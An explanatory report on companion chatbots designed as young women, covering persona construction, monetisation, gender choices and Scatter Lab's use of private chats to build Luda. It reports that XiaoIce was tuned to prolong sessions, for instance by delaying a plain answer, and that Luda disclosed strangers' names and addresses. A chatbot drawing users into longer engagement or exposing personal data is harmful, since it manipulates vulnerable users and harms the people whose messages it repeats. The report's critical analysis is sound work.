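# Companion chatbots designed as young women, and the harms involved

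## What a companion chatbot is and how its persona is made

A companion chatbot is a conversational program that a company sells or offers as a friend, partner or confidant rather than as a tool for tasks. People talk to it by text or voice, mostly on a phone. Its persona is the character they meet, with a name, age, gender, looks, voice, backstory and manner of speaking. Many companies make that character a woman of about 18 to 25. The number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025, according to figures cited in *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of five widely used apps.

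Six products recur in the research and in the public disputes, and companies wrote the personas of four of them. Microsoft released XiaoIce in China in May 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes its persona there as an 18-year-old girl, while *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) gives the age as 19. In March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter, with the speech of an American woman of about 19, and withdrew it within a day after users steered it into racist posts. The South Korean startup Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda (or Iruda, called "Luda" below) on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020, according to Asia Economy's *'Iruda' Engulfed in Discrimination and Hate Controversy*. Luda's persona was a 20-year-old female student, and the company suspended the service within three weeks. Ani, which Elon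 Musk's company xAI added to its Grok app in July 2025, is an animated woman in the style of Japanese cartoons, with a stated age of 22.

The other two leave the persona to the user. Replika, which the company Luka released in November 2017, has each user design a single companion. Character.AI, which two former Google engineers founded in November 2021 according to Contrary Research's *Character.AI*, lets users write characters and talk to the ones other people have written.

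### Companions and assistants

An assistant such as Apple's Siri exists to get something done, so it handles a complaint differently from a companion chatbot. Asia Economy's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI* compares how ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Luda responded when a user wrote, "I don't even have time to eat." ChatGPT suggested simple foods and cooking in advance. Luda answered, "Tell your boss to come out, people need to eat." Luda's answer takes the user's side, as a friend might, but doesn't solve the problem.

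Companion chatbots and assistants can work in nearly the same way. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, read the code of four open-source companions and four open-source assistants. Both groups stored memories, ran the language model on a timer while the user was away, and sent unprompted messages. The developers used these mechanisms for different purposes. An assistant called Sentient used the idle time to merge duplicate records and resolve contradictions in them. A companion called pulse saved a note about the bot's own quiet afternoon and later fed it back to the model so that the bot could mention it.

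*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) distinguishes companions from tools by memory, treating a lasting record of each user as essential to a companion and optional for a tool. However, *Digital Companionship* (2025) notes that people also use assistants for comfort and companions for practical help, and that some assign ChatGPT or Claude a persona and keep up the relationship themselves.

The American states of California and New York define companion chatbots differently, the first by what a system can do and the second by what it was designed to do. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers systems with human-like responses that are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and able to sustain a relationship over several interactions. It excludes bots that businesses use only for customer service, bots confined to the subject of a video game, and simple voice-controlled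 speakers. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering past sessions, asking unprompted questions about feelings, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A system must have all three features, and those that a company primarily designs and markets for efficiency or research help are exempt. A general assistant that many people use as a confidant therefore seems easier to bring under California's wording than under New York's.

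### The layers of a persona

A persona is a set of settings kept in different parts of the software, and a company can change one without changing the others. For example, Replika users can change their companion's name or gender, and according to Replika's help page, the conversation history and memories will stay the same.

A companion's name, stated age and backstory are usually plain text. In current companions, this text is part of the system prompt, the hidden written instructions for which character a language model should play and how. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. SillyTavern is a free program for running such characters. According to *Character Design*, a page of its documentation, SillyTavern sends the character's name, description, personality and scenario to the model with every request, followed by as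 much of the recent chat as fits.

One model can therefore play any number of characters. Chai, another companion app, tells developers in *Prompt Guiding Explained* that a single model will be the "engine" for characters drawn from about five million made by users. Each character consists of a name, a persona text and a sample conversation. Changing a character's stated age from 19 to 25 means editing only a few words, so age is the easiest part of the persona to correct for appearances' sake, but the face, voice and way of talking can still suggest someone younger.

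XiaoIce came before system prompts, and Microsoft's engineers stored its persona as fields in a profile: age 18, gender female, a list of interests, a list of character traits and the occupation "AI chatbot". The software turned these into numbers and used them whenever it chose or composed a reply. To show why this mattered, Zhou and colleagues describe a generator without a persona that gave its age as 16 and then, when the user reworded the question, as 18. XiaoIce kept to 18. When a user asked whether it had also been 18 the year before, it replied that it had made a wish to stay 18 forever.

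Companies advise users who write their companion's backstory. Replika recommends short third-person statements, such as "Catrina loves hiking", and suggests phrasing them positively because its system handles negatives badly. This advice is about details such as hobbies, but a reviewer might keep it in mind when a company cites a prompt instruction beginning with "never" as a safeguard.

A chatbot's speech style comes partly from description and partly from example. SillyTavern's users write a first message, which sets the length and tone of later ones, and sample dialogues for the model to imitate. The samples drop out as the chat fills the available space, so a character's manner may drift in a long conversation. On Replika, a user who wants a sassier companion buys the "Sassy" trait with in-app coins or gems, according to Replika's *How do Traits and Interests work*. A character's writer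 does not fully control its style. Character.AI's guide for creators, *Character Book*, lists users' star ratings, the user's self-description and the current conversation as influences alongside the written attributes.

The chatbot's picture and voice are separate from its language model. The picture, or avatar, is a setting in the app. Replika's users choose one during setup, and only subscribers can change it later. Another program turns the model's finished text into speech. Shum and colleagues describe training XiaoIce's voice on a large body of conversational speech to give it the casual, emotional tone that ordinary text-to-speech lacked.

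Memory is a store of records about the user. The software searches it and adds what it finds to the model's input. Replika shows some of these records in a Memory tab. It draws others from patterns in the whole chat history, and the user cannot see those in the same way. Products vary a good deal in what they store. Feng and colleagues found that an assistant called GAIA kept only what the user had stated, while a companion called Miru kept the model's impressions of the user, which the user never confirmed. A warm and familiar reply looks the same in either case, so a reviewer has to ask for the records to tell which kind a product keeps.

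### Stored replies and composed replies

The persona also depends on how the program produces its sentences. A retrieval chatbot selects a prewritten message from a response database, while a generative chatbot uses a language model to compose its answer word by word.

When a user says they have no time to eat, a retrieval chatbot searches its database for similar earlier messages. It might find that somebody once wrote "so busy I skipped lunch" and a friend replied, "Again? Go and get something right now." The chatbot sends the friend's reply unchanged. The reply sounds human because a person wrote it, but "again" makes no sense if the user has never complained before. A generative chatbot uses the user's message, the persona text and the recent chat to write a new sentence, such as "Is it still that report? Eat first, it can wait." The report may be one the user mentioned that morning,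 or the chatbot may have invented it.

In the generative case, the model gives every possible next word a probability, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of those steps:

p(reply) = p(word 1 | context) × p(word 2 | context, word 1) × p(word 3 | context, words 1 and 2) × …

The context includes the persona, which is how "18, affectionate, sympathetic" can tilt every word.

XiaoIce used both methods. For each message, it retrieved up to 400 candidate replies from a database of paired messages and replies, composed up to 20 more, and ranked them all. Zhou and colleagues report that by 2018, 70% of its responses came from its own past conversations with users. The first Luda, a retrieval chatbot, selected its replies from about 100 million sentences that women in their twenties had written in private chats, according to the South Korean privacy regulator's findings in a news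 report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Scatter Lab released the successor, Luda 2.0, in October 2022. It composes its replies with a model called Luda Gen 1, according to Yoon's *이루다 Overview* (2023). Replika combines language models with scripted dialogue.

A response database is a finite list, so an inspector can search it for names, addresses or slurs and ask who wrote the sentences. With a generative chatbot, there is no list of future replies to search. The inspector has to read its instructions and training sources, then test it in a large number of conversations.

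### How the companies earn money

Most companion apps are free to start, then charge for more of the relationship. Replika's free version offers friend status, and its help page *How do I change my relationship status* lists "romantic partner" among the options in the paid Pro subscription. New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams* put the price at $69.99 a year or $300 for life at the time, and reported that most subscribers chose a romantic status.

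Companion apps don't make money only from subscriptions. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined (Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky) had an in-app currency, which makes it harder to keep track of real spending. Three of them, Linky, Paradot and Replika, gave users a little of this currency for opening the app each day. These three also scored the relationship in levels, and reaching a higher level could unlock more "intimacy" with the character. HiWaifu played a full-screen video advertisement every time the researcher opened a chat. Replika showed the companion's avatar in the background of its subscription page.

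In all of these schemes the company benefits when users spend more time with the bot. The industry measures this with conversation turns per session (CPS), the average number of exchanges between user and bot in one sitting. Shum and colleagues expect a CPS of 1 from a web search, 1 to 3 from a personal assistant and 10 or more from a social chatbot. A long conversation with an assistant is often a sign of trouble, but XiaoIce was designed for long conversations, and its average CPS reached 23. In one exchange that Shum and colleagues print, a user asks XiaoIce the time. The bot delays its answer to draw the user into talk, then gives the time and asks about travel plans.

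Microsoft's engineers tuned the system to raise this number. They built a component that detected when a user's replies were going flat ("OK", "I see") and brought up a new topic. In a month-long trial, it added 0.5 to the CPS of ordinary chat. Zhou and colleagues argue that averaging over one to six months guards against tricks that only prolong a conversation, since people do not come back to a bot that merely stalls. That seems right, but CPS does not distinguish people who come back because they enjoy the company from people who cannot stop. Microsoft's researchers offered figures like the longest XiaoIce session on record, 7,151 turns over 29 hours and 33 minutes, as evidence of the product's value to users.

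### Who can be harmed

Four groups of people can come to harm: users, people whose messages a company used to build the bot, minors, and women in general.

Users can become dependent, spend more than they meant to, or receive bad advice in a crisis. New York Magazine reported that half of Replika's users were women, although its advertisements featured mostly attractive female avatars and suggested an audience of lonely men.

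The people whose messages are used to make a chatbot may never have heard of it. Luda, for example, replied to users with sentences from other people's private chats.

Minors often use companion chatbots too. They have less experience to judge a simulated romance by, and the law treats them differently. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 that Rauh and colleagues cite, 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% were regular users. Asking users their age is not enough to keep minors out. Replika asks for a date of birth but does not verify it, according to Hwb, the Welsh government's education service.

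Harm to women in general is the hardest of the four to establish. A product that presents a young woman as always available and never offended could affect how its users treat women outside the app. Rauh and colleagues logged 32 instances of objectification or erotica across the five apps, 24 of them in Linky and most of those depicting women, but this count does not measure how users behave elsewhere. The researchers had registered as a man looking to chat with women, though some of the material appeared before they had stated a preference.

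Abuse of a chatbot means insults, threats, sexual harassment or degrading commands that a user sends it. It matters here because of its effects on people, whatever the bot's moral status. Replika's makers tell users that the program is not sentient, even when it produces text saying that it is. Knowing this does not necessarily change how the exchange feels. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions. One had programmed a timer to wake her companion, but was still moved when it then looked up a school she had once regretted not attending. She said that the waking was programmed, but that looking up the school was "something he decided at that moment."

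## Choosing the persona's age and gender

Microsoft and Scatter Lab have both explained why their best-known companions are young women. Microsoft cited conversation data, and Scatter Lab cited the women on its team and in its intended audience. Two broader reasons sometimes given are that people find women warmer and more helpful, and that some customers will pay for a girlfriend. All of these reasons involve claims about users, and a company could check most of those claims before launch.

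### Microsoft's conversation data

Zhou and colleagues describe how Microsoft's team collected human conversations from millions of users and labelled each user as having a "desired" persona or not. Users failed if they made inappropriate requests, or swore or bullied in their replies. Most of those who passed were young women. The team therefore designed the version of XiaoIce for the Chinese messaging app WeChat as an 18-year-old girl who was always reliable, sympathetic and affectionate.

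This finding doesn't point to a particular age, since "young" would fit 25 as well as the 18 or 19 given in Microsoft's papers. The bot's picture suggested someone younger still. *Bias and Fairness in Chatbots* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that XiaoIce appeared to users in a Japanese school uniform.

The inference about gender doesn't account for base rates. Young women could be the majority of those who passed simply because they were the majority of the platform's users. If 700 of every 1,000 users are young women, and 90% of every group write politely, then 630 of the 900 polite users, or 70%, are young women, even though they are no more polite than anyone else. To learn whether young women write more politely, the team would have to compare the share of each group that passed.

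Even if young women were politer, this would only make them a good source of polite sentences. It would not mean that users prefer talking to a young woman, or that they will be polite to one. Microsoft's labels also identified the people who swore, bullied or made inappropriate requests, and some people like that were bound to talk to XiaoIce. The team used the data to decide whom the bot should resemble, but it could also have used the data to estimate roughly how users would treat the bot.

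Microsoft's main evidence of engagement is XiaoIce's average of 23 conversation turns per session, but that number comes from one persona. Microsoft would have needed to test the same software with a male or older character to find out how much the girl's persona contributed. Shum and colleagues credit XiaoIce's improvement over three years to technical upgrades, which would presumably have helped any character.

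The conversations that the researchers chose to print do show the persona's gender affecting the exchanges. In the series from Zhou and colleagues, a male user asks what kind of boys girls like and whether XiaoIce has ever been in love, and the bot replies that this is its little secret. About three weeks later, when he remarks on how fast it replies, it tells him it would do anything for him. Shum and colleagues print a 34-turn conversation in which a woman, tired and awake after midnight, gradually opens up about her boyfriend. The man's sessions read like the start of a courtship, while the woman's reads like a talk with a close friend. A female persona may therefore appeal to men and women for different reasons, which a single average for both groups hides.

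### Luda's makers and its audience

Choi Ye-ji, Scatter Lab's product chief, said in a broadcast interview quoted in Jiwon Jenn Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* (2025) that the company had considered both male and female characters for Luda. It chose a woman because most of the development team were women and thought they would be better at creating one. Choi added that the main target audience was teenage girls and women in their twenties and thirties.

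Scatter Lab made a similar point in *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (Chea, 2021), responding to critics who had imagined that misogynistic men in their thirties invented an obedient, cute 20-year-old. The company said that women in their twenties and thirties who cared about women's rights had developed Luda, and it denied that they had made the bot for sexual harassment. Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, has also defended its bots as "built by women" and not just for men, according to *AI chatbots are stereotyped as for lonely men* (Hinchliffe and Abrams, 2024).

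Oh answers that Scatter Lab's chief executive, its co-founders and most of its software developers and engineers are men. Both descriptions could be accurate if women wrote the character at a company that men founded and mostly staffed. To settle the matter, a reviewer would need to ask who proposed the persona, who could have vetoed it, and whether anyone objected. The makers' gender is evidence about their intentions and perhaps about how well they wrote the dialogue, but it is little evidence of how users will treat the character, since even an all-female team could create one that users harass.

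Oh also calls the audience argument simplistic, saying it treats the persona as a matter of marketing and assumes that closeness and friendliness are a woman's job. Luda's pictures showed a slender young woman with large eyes, flawless skin and crop tops, which Oh thinks suited male fantasies whatever the company intended. Scatter Lab also removed conversations from its data that did not fit the persona of a female student, such as those about professional work or military service, which is compulsory for South Korean men.

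Journalists' reports about Luda's users only partly match Choi's description. In early January 2021 the bot had about 320,000 users, of whom 85% were teenagers and 12% were in their twenties, according to Choi Eun-young in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?*. That leaves 3% for all other ages, so women in their thirties can have been only a tiny part of the audience. The total later passed 750,000, and teenagers still made up more than 80%, as Lee Hyo-jin reported in *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics*. Neither reporter gives a split by gender, so the figures can't confirm or refute the claim about teenage girls.

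The suitable age for a persona depends partly on the age of its audience. A 20-year-old student may seem a natural friend for women in their twenties. But because the audience was mostly teenagers, the company had put an adult persona in private conversation with many minors, and it needed to decide what would happen when one of them flirted.

Scatter Lab could have learned this in advance. Its chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, told Chea that about 2,000 people had used Luda in a pilot lasting around six months. The company used their conversations to compile a list of words to ban. It could also have used the pilot to count users by age and gender and record how each group spoke to the bot. When a company cites its audience, a reviewer should ask for such figures.

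After the scandal, Scatter Lab discarded the old training data and trained Luda 2.0 on new data without specific gender or age information, according to Asia Economy. The company still presented the bot as a female student in her twenties, as Lee Seungjin reported in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*. Even if the first Luda's persona was tied to its training data, the company could have given the second a different age or gender.

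### Women as the default for helpful machines

Much of the criticism of female companions began with voice assistants. *I'd Blush If I Could*, a 2019 UNESCO report by West and colleagues, takes its title from Siri's answer at the time to a sexist insult. As Oh summarises the argument, companies gave assistants the voices of young, friendly women, which fitted the stereotype of the female helper, and made them deflect or apologise when users verbally sexually harassed them. Users were thus given an imitation woman who takes orders and tolerates, or even seems to invite, men's advances.

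In *Alexa, Google, Siri*, Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2021) follow West and colleagues in arguing that such designs can reinforce stereotypes and encourage misogynistic behaviour, and that the problem grows as the systems become more human-like. The last point applies especially to companions, since their makers want them to seem human. Other parts of the argument need adapting, because an assistant appears subservient by carrying out commands, and a companion carries out few. But a companion is always available, always interested and seldom annoyed, which also fits a stereotype of women.

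Technology companies have often replied that female voices are easier to recognise and more pleasant to hear. Oh considers this a cultural habit without scientific support. The research on preferences is mixed. Adewumi, Liwicki and Liwicki (2022), in *State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI*, cite work in which users often preferred agents that matched the stereotype for a task, and note that some people find an ungendered, robotic voice eerie. Abercrombie and colleagues, however, cite a 2020 survey in which most participants said they would prefer a non-gendered voice to a recognisably male or female one. People's answers about a hypothetical voice may not predict what they choose in an app, so these findings don't establish which voice users of a particular product would prefer.

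In a 2020 study, Feine and colleagues examined the names, avatars and descriptions of text chatbots and found that more than 75% presented as female, as Abercrombie and colleagues report. Two years later, Adewumi and colleagues looked at 100 systems and found a much lower share, with 37 female, 20 male, 40 without a gender and 3 that offered both. Of the systems with a single gender, 65% were female.

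The gender split also depended heavily on where Adewumi and colleagues looked. Of 20 chatbots on Facebook Messenger, 65% had no gender and 25% were female. Of eight popular commercial systems, among them XiaoIce, Siri and Alexa, five were female and none was genderless. Female systems outnumbered male ones in every group. However, these collections mixed research prototypes, contest winners and business chatbots with a few companions, so they are better evidence of designers' general habits than of today's companion market.

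Companies can also deny that a product has a gender without changing how people see it. In April 2021, Alexa and Siri answered questions about their gender by saying they had none. Abercrombie and colleagues gathered about 39,000 reviews and forum posts and counted the pronouns people used for each assistant. For Siri, 81% of the pronouns were "she" or "her", although Siri also came with male voices. For Alexa, the share was between 70% and 77%, depending on the website. Google Assistant had a female voice by default but no human name, and people most often called it "it", at 55% of pronouns in app reviews and 80% on Reddit. Three products are too few to be sure that the name made the difference. Still, a reviewer should look at the name, voice and picture before accepting a company's statement that its bot is neutral.

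### Selling a girlfriend

xAI made little effort to present Ani as anything but a romantic product. It launched the character for Grok's paying users with an outfit that Ani could remove down to underwear on command, and with an "affection system" in which the user's choices affected how warmly the character responded, according to Desmarais, in *Elon Musk's Grok releases two new 'AI companions,' including an anime girlfriend*. The company also advertised for an engineer to work on "waifus", a term for fictional characters whom fans adopt as romantic partners.

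Romantic demand is probably the most credible commercial reason. Most of Replika's subscribers chose a romantic status, but half of its users were women, so wanting a romantic companion does not necessarily mean wanting a young woman. xAI evidently saw a second market, because Musk announced a male companion called Valentine the same week Ani appeared.

What users say they want from a relationship with a chatbot often doesn't depend on its gender. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) read 2,078 Reddit posts from communities frequented by Character.AI's users. Some wrote that a chatbot let them feel loved or looked after by a partner for the first time. Others valued a companion who was there when friends and family were not, or wanted to explore sexual interests. One feared never finding a human partner as perfect as the chatbot. People who post in these forums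 are not typical of all users, but their wishes could lead a designer to create a boyfriend as easily as a girlfriend.

A company that sells romance also has to be more careful about the persona's age. Ani is meant to be 22, but an employee of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, reported getting the character to describe itself as a child after minimal testing. The employee had not yet turned on its adult mode. An adult age in the persona text is therefore weak evidence that a character will remain an adult in conversation. When Ani launched, the app stores still listed Grok as suitable for users aged 12 and over.

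### Male personas and women users

Scatter Lab later made a male companion, Kang Daon, a 25-year-old art student. Asia Economy describes his personality as attentive and warmly comforting, while Luda is lively. The company worked with a design studio to give him a human-like appearance and posted scenes from his daily life on Instagram. Daon shows that the company could write a warm and caring man, but not that a male friend would have attracted as many people as Luda, because Asia Economy gives no separate usage figures for him.

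The company's later app, Zeta, offers a large number of characters, many of them written by users, in stories drawn in the style of Japanese cartoons. About 65% of its users are female and 87% are in their teens or twenties, according to company figures reported in *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens* (Moon, 2025). Its popular characters include a cold, obsessive gang boss, a schoolgirl who bullies the user, and a tragic romantic hero called Kwon Seo-hyuk, who had taken part in more than 56 million user interactions by February 2025. Zeta's product lead, Jung Ji-su, told Moon that the team had expected people to enjoy slightly more variety, and had not planned for a million characters.

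Scatter Lab said it gave Luda a woman's persona partly because it expected women to use it. On Zeta, a mostly female audience spends a great deal of time with male characters. But Luda was supposed to be a friend, while Zeta's leading men are mostly love interests, and women might want a female friend and a male lover. A company therefore cannot choose a persona's gender based on its audience's gender until it has also decided what kind of relationship it is selling.

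Women in China have formed strong attachments to male personas too. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Li Linlin, 24, who exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him. Large companies had closed their companion services to comply with rules that took effect in July 2026. Another woman, Song Wenxin, suspected that the government wanted to stop women from becoming too absorbed in such apps to have children. These individual cases don't show how many Chinese women use AI boyfriends.

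In the largest recent count, Kieserman and colleagues collected the public descriptions of 5,761,412 Character.AI characters between April and August 2025. They then examined two English-language samples, one of the 1,468 most popular characters and one of 1,000 drawn at random. They used a language model to extract each character's stated gender and age, and checked the results by hand for 149 characters.

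| What the description states | Popular sample | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Any gender | 88% | 76% |
| Of these: at least one male character | 87% | 79% |
| Of these: at least one female character | 17% | 24% |
| Any age | 23% | 16% |
| Of these: under 13 | 4% | 4% |
| Of these: 13 to 17 | 21% | 28% |
| Of these: 18 to 25 | 44% | 38% |
| Of these: over 25 | 37% | 34% |

Some of the shares add up to more than 100% because one chatbot can contain several characters. Male characters were far more common than female ones in both samples. The most common stated age was 18 to 25, but most descriptions gave no age, so only about 10% of the popular characters and 6% of the random ones had a stated age in that range. Kieserman and colleagues counted gender and age separately, so their table doesn't show how many characters were women of 18 to 25.

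The earlier counts mostly recorded what companies and researchers had chosen, while Character.AI's descriptions come from users writing for themselves and each other, so this count does not reverse the earlier ones. The collection also missed some popular characters based on real people and on series such as Harry Potter, and we can't infer the gender of a character's users from the gender of the character. Still, the count undermines the idea that users of companion platforms mainly want young women.

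A male persona does not get rid of stereotypes either. Among the popular characters, 63% had descriptions that set up an intimate relationship with the user, 26% involved unequal power, 18% an unhealthy attachment and 22% violence or abuse. The character usually held the power, for example as the user's boss, and 8% of the popular characters belonged to the mafia or other organised crime. Kieserman and colleagues cite an earlier exploration of the platform in which masculine bots were typically dominant, cold and possessive, and feminine ones caring. A designer who changes a persona from a woman to a man may therefore just replace the stereotype of a tolerant woman with that of a controlling man.

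### Other personas a designer could choose

Lee Jae-woong, an entrepreneur who had run the car-sharing company Socar, wrote on Facebook that a woman of Luda's age "can easily become the target of sexual harassment in our society". He argued that Scatter Lab should have kept this in mind and picked another age and gender. Scatter Lab's reply that women had made Luda with good intentions does not address his argument, which is about what the company could foresee.

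A more serious objection is that Lee's advice removes female characters because of how some users behave. Adewumi and colleagues raise this when they ask whether developers should give up female agents or users should change their attitudes. No real woman should lose a job because she is harassed, but a persona loses nothing when a company decides not to create it. Lee's argument seems strong against offering a young woman as the only character, as Scatter Lab did in 2020. It is weaker against including one in a varied set, where users who want a female friend can still have one.

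A male persona is the most direct alternative. Kang Daon and Zeta are some evidence that it is commercially possible. In one experiment cited by Adewumi and colleagues, users abused a male agent less than a female or an androgynous one. The designer would still have to avoid the menace and possessiveness common on Character.AI.

Offering personas of different genders keeps any one gender from representing the product, and creating them need not take long. Asia Economy reports that Scatter Lab's platform for business customers takes two to three months to create an AI with a specific persona. The company's first partner, SK Telecom, used it to add several characters to its assistant, including a fearless job seeker and a warm, caring friend. A reviewer should check which character appears first and which one the advertisements feature, since a company can offer a balanced set and still steer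 most users to the young woman.

Companies can go further and let users choose. Apple announced in March 2021 that people would select Siri's voice when setting up a device, as the UNESCO report had recommended. This removes the company's default, and Replika takes a similar approach. But on Character.AI, where users write the characters, more than a fifth of the popular descriptions that stated an age included a character aged 13 to 17. A company that lets users design a romantic partner therefore needs to set a minimum age for the persona and enforce it in pictures and backstories as well as in the age field.

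A non-human persona, such as an animal or an openly artificial character, makes it harder to see the bot as a stand-in for women. Google Assistant's example suggests that a non-human name may help. But people tend to assign a gender even to an ambiguous voice, according to research cited by Abercrombie and colleagues, and about half of the participants in the 2020 survey wanted their ideal assistant to have a human identity. A non-human character isn't necessarily kinder, either. xAI launched Ani with Bad Rudy, a red panda that insults users in vulgar language.

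Making the persona older answers the part of Lee's argument about age, and it works with any gender. There is some sign of demand for older characters, since more than a third of the Character.AI descriptions that stated an age included a character over 25. A romantic character of 35 or 40 is also much more clearly an adult than one of 18 or 19. To get this benefit, the designer has to change more than the stated age, and then test whether the character keeps its age when a user pushes it to be younger.

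## Teaching the persona to talk from private messages

After Scatter Lab chose a 20-year-old student as Luda's persona, it needed sentences that such a student might send to a friend. The company had already released several apps that analysed people's private chats, and it built Luda from the chats that customers had uploaded to them.

### From relationship advice to a chatbot

The best known of these apps was Science of Love. As Oh describes it, a customer exported a chat from KakaoTalk, the messaging app that more than 90% of South Koreans use, and paid about $4.50 to find out whether the other person seemed to have romantic feelings for them. The app based its answer on how quickly each person replied, who texted first, and which phrases and emoticons they used. Another Scatter Lab app, Text At, also collected KakaoTalk chats.

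South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) investigated how the company used this material, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* presents the commission's findings in English. Scatter Lab trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users, an average of nearly 15,700 each. The response database held 100 million messages from women in their twenties.

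Scatter Lab used the 9.4 billion messages to train the model to judge which reply suits which message. According to Yoon, its engineers hid words in real chats and had the model guess them, and also trained it to recognise whether sentences were in the right order. They used only casual chat because this worked better for small talk than adding text such as Wikipedia articles. Between 2019 and 2020, the training text grew from 32 to 400 gigabytes.

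The engineers then adapted the model to choose replies. In Yoon's example, a user asks what to have for dinner tonight. The model scores stored messages by their similarity to the question: 0.9 for "What should I eat for dinner?", 0.6 for "Wow, I'm really hungry" and 0.01 for "Did you sleep well?" The bot sends the reply paired with the best match, a suggestion to have noodles in black bean sauce. A later version shortlisted replies by meaning, then used a second model to rank them based on the recent conversation.

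The engineers also removed duplicates, poor replies and replies that did not fit the persona from the response database, including talk of military service and professional work.

### Whose words the persona selected

The persona therefore determined whose messages Luda could repeat. Luda could send a young woman's message to a stranger word for word. Men and older women also contributed to the training data, but the model only turned their messages into numbers. If Scatter Lab had built its later male companion, Kang Daon, in the same way, young men would have faced most of the risk of having their messages repeated.

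The women whose messages Luda drew on had mostly been writing to boyfriends or to men they were interested in. Oh points out that the data reflected how young women behave in heterosexual romance, which may have influenced the stereotypes in the bot's replies. The data also suited the product badly, because Scatter Lab presented Luda as everyone's first AI friend and most of its users were teenagers. When a teenager flirted, the closest match in the database could easily be something a woman had written to her partner. Chats between friends would have been a better source.

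Oh also notes that Scatter Lab had, at most, the consent of the person who uploaded a conversation, and that the other person in it had no way of knowing about it. Selecting messages by persona could make this worse. Suppose a man uploads his chat with a 24-year-old woman to find out whether she likes him. He has accepted the app's terms and she has agreed to nothing, but only her messages go into the response database, because they suit a female student and his don't.

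Neither the Future of Privacy Forum nor Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* reports how many of the 100 million messages came from women in this position. The share could be large, since the app was meant to analyse what somebody else had written. The chats would also have mentioned friends, relatives and colleagues who were not part of the conversation.

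These people could hardly ask the company to remove their words. In January 2021 Scatter Lab offered to delete users' data on request but did not explain how to ask, according to Cho's *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy*. A woman who didn't know that someone had uploaded her chat had no reason to ask. The PIPC later decided that even the customers had not validly consented to this use.

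### How names and addresses could surface

Luda gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers, according to Kim (2021) in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data*. Oh adds that some addresses included the apartment building and unit number. Bu reported in *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues* that some users said Luda began to write in a tone similar to an ex-partner's after they told it the ex-partner's pet name for them. This is weak evidence of a leak, because many couples use the same pet names and write to each other in similar ways.

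A retrieval chatbot can reveal an address while working as its engineers intended. When a friend asks "Where do you live?", the natural reply is an address, and when a friend offers to pay someone back for lunch, it is an account number. The model had learned from billions of messages which replies follow which questions, so it would rate such replies highly.

The size of the database matters too. If one stored reply in 100,000 held an address, a database of 100 million replies would hold 1,000 addresses. A filter that caught 99% of them would still leave 10, and with hundreds of thousands of people talking to the bot, somebody would probably come across one. A user who kept asking where Luda lived would be more likely to find one, because those questions would draw replies from the part of the database that held the addresses.

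Removing duplicates normally improves a response database, but it doesn't protect privacy. If 50,000 women wrote "haha okay", the engineers can keep just one copy. A sentence with somebody's address in it is usually unique, so it stays, and such sentences become a larger share of what is left.

Scatter Lab denied that identifying details remained in the data. In its statement of 11 January 2021, which Bu reported in *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*, the company said it had removed names, nicknames, email addresses, and all digits and English text. Its chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, later told Chea that about 20 screenshots had caused the controversy, and that 19 of them were "either manipulated or mosaics". In Korean, a "mosaic" usually means a partly blurred image.

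The PIPC's findings contradict the company on the training data. Jo reports that Scatter Lab did nothing to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses before training the model. Park (2021), in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*, adds that the regulator objected to the company sharing chats from the response database without pseudonymising them, that is, altering them so that nobody could be identified without additional information. These findings make the users' reports much easier to believe, though they don't prove that any particular screenshot was real.

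Even the filter Scatter Lab described would have missed many personal details. Koreans write the names of people, neighbourhoods and apartment buildings in Korean letters, so an address stripped of digits and English text could lose its flat number and keep everything else. People can also spell out numbers as words. Names are even harder to filter out, because many Korean given names are also ordinary words. Luda's Korean name, Iruda, is a verb meaning "to achieve". A filter that deleted every possible name would also remove ordinary words from many sentences, while a less aggressive one would let real names through.

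Cha, Kwon and colleagues report in *A Study on Identifying Personal Information on Conversational Text Data* that companies have often searched free text for personal information with regular expressions. These are fixed patterns, such as three digits, a hyphen and four more digits, and they suit phone numbers better than names or descriptions of where somebody lives. Park, a lawyer, concludes that finding and removing all the personal information in this kind of text is extremely difficult in practice.

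Scatter Lab also argued that the database held only separate sentences, as Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. Separating the sentences makes it harder to piece together someone's life from several messages, but it doesn't protect a person whose name and address appear in the same sentence.

### The files on GitHub

Scatter Lab exposed some of the chats on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, as well as through Luda's answers. The public files for an AI model it kept there from October 2019 to January 2021 included 1,431 KakaoTalk messages. The PIPC found 22 names without surnames and 34 place names in them, as well as people's genders and relationships to each other. Jo and Park both describe the places as districts and neighbourhoods, but the Future of Privacy Forum says in its English summary that the count excludes these.

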